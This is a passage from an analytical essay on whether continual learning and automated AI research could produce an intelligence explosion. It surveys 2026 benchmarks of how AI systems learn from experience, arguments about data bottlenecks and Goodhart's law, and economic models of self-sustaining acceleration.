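Because an adapted model can be copied, this reply is strong for work that many people do in roughly the same way. Spending $1 million to adapt a model to a task that 10,000 clerks share costs $100 per clerk, but spending that much to adapt one to a single laboratory's slides makes no sense. The disagreement is partly about how much of a typical job is specific to one workplace, as the slides are.

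In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes Patel's claim that existing training methods differ in kind from human learning. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, works similarly. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

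### The broadly deployed intelligence explosion

Patel expects continual learning, once it works, to lead to what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It begins with a model that can learn on the job about as well as a person. Its developer deploys many copies in different jobs, such as checking invoices, editing videos and examining slides. Each copy learns from corrections and from the results of its work. The developer periodically trains these lessons into one central model, as the researcher Beren Millidge suggested to Patel. New copies then start work with the experience of all the earlier ones. They are better at their jobs, so firms can give them harder work, which teaches them more.

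In Patel's account, the model gets better by doing work, and nobody has to invent a new algorithm. A person might spend forty years in one career, while 100,000 copies of the model working for a year would gain 100,000 years of experience across every occupation they work in. Patel thinks such a system might soon amount to a superintelligence. In Davidson's model, by contrast, the use of AI across the economy helps progress mainly by paying for more computing power.

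Merging what the copies learn could be difficult. One firm might teach its copy to release small payments without approval, while another treats that as misconduct. A central model that blended the two rules would be wrong at both firms, so it would have to learn where each rule applies. Greenblatt adds that if learning from few examples takes a lot of computing power, the explosion might not be fast.

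Firms already use AI for work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, so learning could begin there and spread. Without such work, the process would never start if firms refused to employ AI that can't learn and AI couldn't learn until firms employed it. Starting this way would make the early part of the process slower than the description suggests.

Patel doesn't expect one company to get far ahead of its rivals. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this could be powerful, and researchers are still improving it. In December 2025 he expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but thought that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years. He also expects rivals to work out how an early version functions by using it,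 and to copy it soon afterwards. Data from chatbot users hasn't given the leading company the growing advantage that was predicted. Quick imitation limits how far one company can get ahead, but it doesn't slow AI progress as a whole, and might speed it up.

Diminishing returns would slow the whole process. In the fuller text that Grilo reposted, Patel says that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and that the millionth might see almost nothing new. He suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies. As a made-up example, suppose

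errors = *A* × *N*^(−0.3),

where *N* is the number of deployed copies and *A* is the number of errors with a single copy. If *A* is 1,000, then 1,000 copies bring the errors down to about 126, and 1,000,000 copies bring them down to about 16. Each thousandfold increase leaves an eighth of the errors. The first increase removes 874 of them and the second removes only 110, although it takes 999,000 more copies.

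Removing those last 110 errors could still matter a great deal. A firm might need a person to check AI work that contains 126 serious mistakes, but not work that contains 16. The economic effect could therefore grow quickly even while learning slows down. In each new kind of work, the first thousand copies would again learn quickly.

### What AI systems retained in 2026

Several experiments from 2026 measured how much AI systems learn after training. All of them kept the model's parameters fixed, so the systems could learn only by keeping notes or records.

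*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tests AI systems on 20 text games with hidden rules that a model couldn't know from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each system played every game five or ten times and could draw on its earlier attempts. Between the first two or three attempts and the last two or three, scores converted to a common scale rose by 23 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 24 for GPT-6 Astra and 25 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Opus 5.5 had the highest average over all attempts, at 61.

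Li and colleagues also tested two models in a simpler set-up, with and without records of their past attempts. Claude Opus 5 gained 11 points with the records and lost 5 without them. Kimi K3 gained 17 points with the records and almost nothing without them. This is good evidence that the systems were learning from experience.

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84 on average, compared with 80 for Opus 5.5 and 82 for Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Choosing the best of more than 20 students favours the humans, and over all attempts those students averaged 54, less than Opus 5.5. So in short games with clear scores, the best AI systems already learn about as well as very good students. The students were more willing to try something different. After a worse attempt, the top three set a new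 personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the AI systems.

Some of the results support Patel's doubts about summaries. Kimi K3 did better with complete records of its attempts than with any method that summarised them as lessons. In a game about making gems, one system failed once and then wrote itself a rule that excluded many untried combinations, including one that would have worked. Opus 5, however, scored higher with two of the summarising methods than with complete records. Keeping complete records also becomes impractical over months of work, because they grow longer than a model can read at once.

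Some models were worse at learning general rules than at learning what had worked last time. When Li and colleagues changed the characters and layouts between attempts but kept the rules, Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

#### Learning from corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested models on something closer to office work, using 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The models attempted each task four times and wrote notes for themselves after each attempt. For comparison, the same models worked without notes but could search about 700 documents describing the bank's policies.

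When Mistral Large learned only whether it had succeeded, its notes raised its success rate to 1.6 times the rate without notes. When it also saw the correct actions after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the rate without notes. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without notes. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 25% to 40% with corrections. These averages include the first attempt at each task, when the notes could not yet contain lessons from that task.

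Retention was good but imperfect. After solving a task, Mistral Large, learning only from success and failure, solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time. If that rate stayed constant, it would solve the task on all of the next three attempts about 68% of the time, which is much less reliable than a bank would expect a clerk to be.

The experiment repeated identical tasks, so a model that had seen the correct actions could succeed largely by remembering them. The three researchers also work for The Memory Company, which makes the note-keeping system they tested. The most interesting result for Patel's argument is that models could use each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate was 22 percentage points higher with Sonnet 5's notes than with none, and Sonnet 5's was about 7 points higher with Mistral Large's notes. Copies in different jobs could share lessons this way without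 retraining, although both models here worked on the same tasks.

#### Work that builds on earlier work

The *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer responsible for an old processor design first finds out which bug fixes affect it, and later adapts the fixes, tests them and writes notices for customers. A system must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the 600 assignments when it could submit its work once, and 48% when it received feedback after a failure and could try again. With feedback, it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks, or 23%.

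These figures don't measure learning on its own, so they aren't clear evidence of a failure to learn. A system passes an assignment only if its work meets every requirement on a list that averages 27 items. A system with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would pass all five only 24% of the time, however well it remembered the earlier ones. Measuring how much its memory helped would require running the same system again with its notes erased before each assignment. The paper recommends this comparison but doesn't include it.

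The software around the model made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments when run in the program Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. Opus 5 also improved more over repeated games in Claude Code than in the general-purpose program Li and colleagues used for their main comparison. Developers can therefore make AI systems better at using experience without waiting for a new model.

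These experiments show that AI systems can already learn a useful amount from a handful of attempts, which was much less clear when Patel first wrote about the problem. But none of them covers the months that Patel's editors needed to become good at their jobs, and none trains one model on what many copies have learned.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better and better at tests but disappoint when deployed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In Reed's view, AI therefore can't become superhuman inside a data centre by automating AI research and enter the wider economy only afterwards, which is the order many people expect.

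On this view, AI becomes good at whatever it practises, which would explain why its abilities are so uneven. Models can beat law graduates in the bar exam but can't do a lawyer's job. The internet contains programmers' actual work, because programs are text, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples of the work itself.

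Reed argues that simulated practice has two weaknesses. First, researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Even in programming, the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the AI solutions that an automatic grader accepts on one well-known test. Second, some information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether customers will prefer a new product until they can buy it, so a simulator can't include the answer. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge no central planner could have.

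Reed also stresses that practice in the real world happens in "serial time", one step after another. Suppose an AI changes how a firm negotiates with its suppliers, and it takes six months to see whether any of them leave. A million copies can try a million approaches at once, but if each round has to build on the results of the last, they can complete only two rounds a year. More computing power helps them plan each round and analyse the results, but doesn't shorten the six months. Learning the skill takes six months if one large round is enough, and ten years if it takes twenty rounds.

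Some kinds of practice are also hard to get permission for. In its account of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, Second Thoughts notes that progress in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people or organisations, which societies limit because of the harm they can do.

Reed admits that parts of the essay are guesswork. He also concedes that AI companies could get their practice by building their own factories or paying workers to wear cameras, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. His argument is weakest for AI research itself, where the developer already has real problems and can see what works. A company could therefore automate its research quickly and still have AI that is mediocre at running a restaurant. It is also uncertain whether the skills that improve AI help in the rest of the economy.

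### Inventing a better way to learn

The research organisation Forethought accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take an enormous amount of data. But its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that automated researchers could first find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. AI companies would then need only a few months to gather enough data for most jobs.

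Reed anticipates this plan and objects that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell good learning algorithms from bad ones without testing them on a wide range of real problems. Forethought replies by distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting on the savannah, but people can also use it to do string theory.

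AI companies could also test for this kind of transfer during development. They might develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then see how fast it learns a computer game, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. If it does well on all of these, Forethought thinks it will probably do well in offices and factories too.

Part of this plan is already possible. Li and colleagues needed no customers to measure how well AI systems learn unfamiliar rules. But their games give a definite score within minutes, and success in them may not carry over to other tasks. Qwen 3.8 Max improved more in the games than any other model in the main comparison, yet it completed at most 3 of the 120 tasks in the *Continual Learning Exam*. Sonnet 5 improved much less in the games and completed 23. The models ran in different software, and exam scores also depend on skills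 the models already had, so this comparison only weakly suggests that Reed may be right.

#### Whether AI that learns poorly could invent it

Patel finds the plan very implausible because researchers have been looking for a human-like learning algorithm for most of a century, and the AI that is supposed to find it would lack a child's basic learning ability. He also thinks AI companies' behaviour shows that they don't believe in the plan. If they expected automated researchers to solve the problem soon, they wouldn't need to pay for training material that teaches models to make a consultant's slides.

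The point about behaviour is weak, because a company can expect a breakthrough and still want to sell something in the meantime. The point about ability is stronger, because people learn research by doing it, and a researcher who can't learn from last month's failed experiments is at a serious disadvantage. Still, inventors don't need to have the ability they are trying to build. The programmers who wrote the best chess programs couldn't beat them.

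Forethought concedes a version of this view. Current models know about AI research because people have written millions of articles and programs that use today's methods. When AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, so AI would have to produce it itself, and it may understand its own invention less well than people would. Better training data will also be harder to create once AI has learned what the best human experts can teach it.

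Forethought expects these problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. For example, suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and lack of data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. The conclusion that progress would still accelerate depends on the proportional delay staying about the same at every stage. If lack of data instead multiplied the three times by 1.5, 3 and 6, each improvement would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

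Greenblatt replies to Patel that for most useful tasks, something other than an inability to learn on the job holds AI back. In June 2025, AI couldn't match what a programmer does in three hours, and he thought this was usually because it got confused or worked badly without supervision. Better models could fix that without any new way of learning. The Bun port a year later fits his view, since Sumner dealt with mistakes by having Claude change the procedure. If AI research is similar, companies could automate it while AI still learns less efficiently than people, and Greenblatt thinks they probably will.

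He supports this with a rough calculation. A human brain performs perhaps 3e23 FLOP in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to soon use 1e27 FLOP for a single training run, about 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If AI could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with the same amount of computation, companies would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI. He therefore expects that AI will either keep learning less efficiently than people for some time or need much more computation to match them.

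Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with most of Patel's essay but gives even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028 instead of 2032. In another comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he says that automated programming and research would speed up the search for it. He thinks it could first arrive in an unfinished form. In *AI 2027*, companies first retrain their models every week, partly on data from real jobs, then every day, and later find a more elegant method.

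#### Gathering the data afterwards

Forethought accepts that AI developed in the data centre couldn't immediately do every job, because even an excellent learner has to see the work. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each occupation. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the rapid progress in the data centre.

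But recording more people doesn't make slow results arrive sooner. Four months of video might miss the annual accounts, and wouldn't show whether customers repaid the loans a bank made in the first week. Old records could fill much of this gap, because the bank knows what happened to the loans it made ten years ago. They would help less with decisions no one had tried, where AI would have to go beyond imitating people.

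Firms may also refuse to share what they know. Private data is many companies' main advantage, and AI companies now win customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought suggests that an AI company could offer a firm far more for its data than the data is worth to the firm, or could train a private version of the model for it. Private versions would protect the firm's advantage but keep its lessons out of the central model, and the explosion Patel describes depends on pooling lessons from many firms.

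Forethought thinks competition will wear down most of this resistance, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, the others will struggle to avoid doing the same. Competition is less likely to have this effect in hospitals and courts. If AI must be deployed in order to improve, rules that keep it out of these places will also keep it from getting good enough for there to be a strong case for letting it in.

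## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Even if AI can learn most jobs only by doing them for customers, AI companies might automate their own research early. How much that would speed up progress depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

Davidson's 2023 model answered this question with assumptions about how AI takes over research tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration from quantities that AI companies could measure. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs don't grow. The paper focuses on this concept because writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), includes cases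 where the gains quickly die out, while others reserve the term for AI that has fully automated its own improvement.

### The condition for acceleration

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a bakery hires 1% more bakers and bakes 0.6% more bread in the same ovens, the elasticity of bread to bakers is 0.6. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more bread raises the bakery's revenue by 0.5%, then 1% more bakers raise its revenue by 0.3%.

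In AI research, the chain closes into a loop. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

The return to research, which Davidson called *r*, is defined here as the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort is 1% higher. The other two factors are also elasticities, which measure how much research effort rises when models become 1% more capable and how much more capable models become when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

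Suppose a company raises its research effort by 10% by hiring more people. If the product of the three factors is 1.2, the resulting models add another 12%, the models after those add 14.4%, and progress accelerates without further hiring. If the product is 0.5, the additions are 5%, then 2.5%, and soon become negligible. The loop still doubles the effect of the hiring in the long run, but progress can't keep accelerating without more outside help.

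Whether AI research keeps accelerating doesn't depend only on whether it is fully automated. In Davidson's model, progress slows down even when AI does all the research if the return to research is below 1. This conflicts with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Acceleration could sustain itself while people still do part of the work, as long as each better model sufficiently increases what people and AI achieve together.

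*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways that better technology can add to research effort before full automation. A 1% improvement in technology lets the same chips do *η*% more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by *μ*%. If people must do 20% of the tasks and *μ* is 0.5, a 10% improvement in technology reduces that share to about 19%. By the weak-link argument, a company with very efficient AI could still make slow progress if *μ* is small.

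### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Since efficiency has grown about as fast as the inputs, they set the return at 1.

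Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Across models, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. They also treat each point as the same proportional gain in capability, which makes the response of capability to efficiency about 6.5.

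With these values, the response of research effort has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points. Unless those points double research productivity, the next doubling of efficiency will take longer than the last.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, published with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, meaning they got four times as much done with AI as without it. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, or a doubling about every 8 points. To reach the threshold, uplift would have had to double every 4.5 points, making it nearly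 twelvefold over those 16 points.

The product of the three estimates is about 0.56. If it stayed constant, AI's help would eventually multiply the effect of growth in staff and chips by about 2.3. That is a substantial contribution, but not enough to make progress self-sustaining.

#### Why the estimate could be wrong

The fourfold figure comes from engineers' reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported uplifts of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold uplift over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

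Even an accurate measure of how much AI raises researchers' productivity would overstate its effect on research, because research also needs computing power. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If salaries are also a third of research spending, and companies divide their money sensibly between staff and chips, quadrupling staff productivity would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

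Uplift may also have grown faster recently than its average over the 16 points. Suppose it reached 1.5 after the first 10 points and went from 1.5 to 4 over the last 6. Growth would still average 9% per point, but uplift would have doubled about every 4.2 points during the last 6, which is just fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of speedup, pointing out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

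Another weakness is the assumption that all research inputs grow at the same rate. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such use were 5% of research spending and kept growing at that rate, total inputs would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be lower, and the threshold would rise to about 21%.

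The estimate of algorithmic progress matters at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates besides the one they use. The table shows what four of these would imply if research inputs still tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
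| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of developing a model, while the threefold estimate covers only the first stage of training. The reported 9% is already above the threshold if the tenfold estimate is right, but AI research is far below it if the threefold estimate is right and true uplift is well below four. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and they could narrow this range by publishing those figures.

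### Fast progress that doesn't feed itself

AI can improve very quickly without self-sustaining acceleration, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a number modelled on the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = potential gain × share that survives ÷ added difficulty.

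Suppose an improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain survives testing and makes it into the next model. Suppose the improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, making further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when this number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

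In Burtsev's basic model, spending more doesn't change the reproduction number, because it speeds up both the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas. A company can therefore make rapid progress with a number below 1. The number can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the acceleration is very weak at first. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these cases, which differ in whether each improvement helps research more than the last one did.

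The length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration, and a shorter cycle would raise the limit. If an improvement takes six months to speed up research and the reproduction number is 1.5, small gains can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, however large the research budget.

Burtsev models how the strength of the feedback could affect takeoff. In his baseline, AI doesn't help with research, AGI arrives in 2050, roughly as expert surveys suggest, and superintelligence follows 72 years later. Weak feedback that never reaches the threshold brings AGI forward by less than three years, but superintelligence by about 22. With very strong feedback, AGI takes four and a half years and superintelligence follows within six months. Burtsev chose most of the parameters to show different patterns, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the weak-feedback case shows that the improvement loop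 can shorten takeoff by about two decades without ever sustaining itself.

Laboratories also learn from each other, so an estimate based on one company, such as Anthropic's, could miss an acceleration across the whole industry. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.6 times as much further improvement there and 0.5 times as much at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one.

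#### Spurts

Acceleration can also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing power, training could become at most twice as efficient, even if AI reduced the computing power needed for one process to nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already gets 50% of the theoretical maximum performance out of its chips can't become more than twice as fast on the same chips.

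METR found signs of such limits when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work kept producing gains for longer, at a cost METR estimates at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' cost curve supports the idea that current AI is good at finding easy improvements and much worse at finding the next ones, though the curve comes from a single run on one narrow problem.

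### Whether computing power holds research back

Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the finished model. If AI provides millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, they might design better experiments or spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe the difference with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another. If labour and computing power matter equally to begin with,

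research effort = (½*K*^*s* + ½*L*^*s*)^(1/*s*), with *s* = 1 − 1/*σ*,

where *K* is computing power and *L* is labour, both measured relative to their starting levels. If labour grows a thousandfold and computing power stays the same, research effort grows about 330-fold when *σ* is 2.58. When *σ* is 0.5, it can't even double. As *σ* approaches zero, extra labour adds nothing.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. On this basis, they estimated *σ* at 2.58.

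They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. These experiments became more expensive even though computing power became cheaper, because the largest models grew so much. Under this assumption, the estimate of *σ* fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the assumption, the same data therefore suggest either that labour can easily replace computing power or that it can't replace it at all.

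If *σ* is above 1, automated research could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If *σ* is below 1, research could accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data include only 27 observations, and the staff figures count people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio is hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate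 fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, though they describe their results as robust.

#### Algorithms that need more chips

Computing power might limit research in another way, because some algorithms only show their full value at a large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements individually saved less than half the computation. Even after adding estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

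Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that this advantage grows to about 350 times at the scale of 2023 models, and they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data.

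The result is extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to small errors in estimating how quickly the older design improves with scale. Still, if Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, much of what looked like progress in algorithms happened because companies kept buying more chips, and progress would have been slower with a fixed supply. Researchers limited to small experiments might also miss the most valuable ideas, because these can look unremarkable until someone tries them at scale.

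Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the past would be a poor guide to what automated researchers could achieve with fixed computing power.

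### What might happen after full automation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could accelerate through software alone. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which implies a return to research above 1. It concludes that the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computing power.

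Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the same feedback in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and estimate how large the AI research workforce could be. They start from the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day. AI systems working on research problems for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens on average. If that is a day's work for one researcher, OpenAI has enough computing power to run about 20 million AI researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems.

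They also calculate how fast progress might become, using earlier estimates that put the return at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With the average values behind these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

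This is much more dramatic than Cunningham and colleagues' result, mainly because it applies to a later stage. They estimate, based on the fourfold uplift, that doubling algorithmic efficiency currently adds about 0.56 of a doubling to research effort. Chan and colleagues assume it would add a whole doubling after full automation, but they call this assumption potentially questionable for models that become more capable rather than cheaper to run.

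They discuss four frictions that could slow the process down.

- **Diminishing returns.** Ideas get harder to find, and a very large workforce might duplicate its own efforts. The central estimates of the return to research are all above 1, but for two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may be too high for a period when it isn't.
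- **Computing power and data.** Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on experiments mixed, for the reasons Whitfill and Wu give. They expect a lack of data to matter less in AI research, where AI can quickly test its own changes, than in fields such as biology.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** These need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.
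- **Processes that take a fixed time.** The most important is probably the training run, which can take three months or more.

The time needed for training runs could limit how much AI research speeds up. In the 17-month calculation, the last doubling takes only about two weeks. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, progress could never exceed 1.5 times its starting speed. Developers could get around this limit by putting several improvements into each run, or by improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help.

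Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats research that has to happen in sequence as another possible cause of delay. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, adding AI researchers does little to shorten the series, as with the practice on the job that Reed describes. Economists have mostly tested their models of research on fields growing by a few percent a year, so applying them to an overnight increase in researchers is risky.

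### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if AI research accelerates, economic growth might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. Their condition for acceleration includes only narrow capabilities. The improvement loop can therefore get stronger while AI hardly improves at most other work.

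AI might, for example, become extremely good at rewriting training code to run faster. It could test each change within minutes, keep the ones that worked and use the computing time saved to train a successor that was even better at the same work. But the successor might still misjudge which suppliers the invoice clerk's employer should trust, because nothing in its training depended on getting that right. AI research could then speed up for years while the clerk's job stayed much the same.

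Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much of programming. Some parts of the economy would change quickly, while messier fields lagged.

Whether progress would spread from narrow to broad capabilities depends partly on what the automated researchers find. If they only made existing methods more efficient, progress would take longer to reach much of the economy. But they might discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples, as Forethought expects, and a narrow acceleration would then lead to a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think AI might be good at making measurable improvements and poor at finding such breakthroughs.

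The distinction also affects their calibration. The ECI is a single score, so the figure of 15% per point is an average over whatever the benchmarks measure. If recent models have improved more at research than their scores suggest, the improvement loop could already be stronger than it looks, even if there is little sign of this in other work.

### How adoption pays for research

All the estimates above assume no additional chips or data. In practice, adoption brings in money and data for later models, and Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting effects economic feedback loops. The money can buy computing power to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers.

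These loops add to the effect of AI research on itself, so acceleration can sustain itself even if software research alone falls short. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It models an economy in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Growth becomes explosive if these technological loops and the economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if, as with the two laboratories, no single loop is strong enough by itself.

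World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output, whether the AI does research or provides a service.

In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so this result marks when the model stops being realistic and should not be read as a forecast. The simulation still suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a lot once AI does all software research. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

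The loops also work at different speeds. Better software takes effect much sooner than better or more numerous chips, but the software loop is the least likely to sustain an acceleration by itself, according to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*. It gives that loop about a 50% chance, compared with about 65% for the loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% for the one in which AI helps produce more chips.

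Slow deployment would weaken the economic loops first. Suppose two AI companies start with the same revenue and spend the same fixed share of it on computing power for training. One company's revenue triples every year, while the other's doubles because its customers take longer to adopt its models. After three years, the first company can spend about 3.4 times as much on training as the second. By the ECI relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, that difference alone corresponds to about 8 points, half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

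So far, AI companies have paid for most of their growth with investors' money rather than revenue, which has protected research from slow adoption. But those investors expect revenue later. If customers adopted AI much more slowly than investors had planned for, companies would find it harder to raise money for the next generation of chips. How much this slowed research would depend on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and Whitfill and Wu's data don't settle that question.

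## How quickly capability has turned into output

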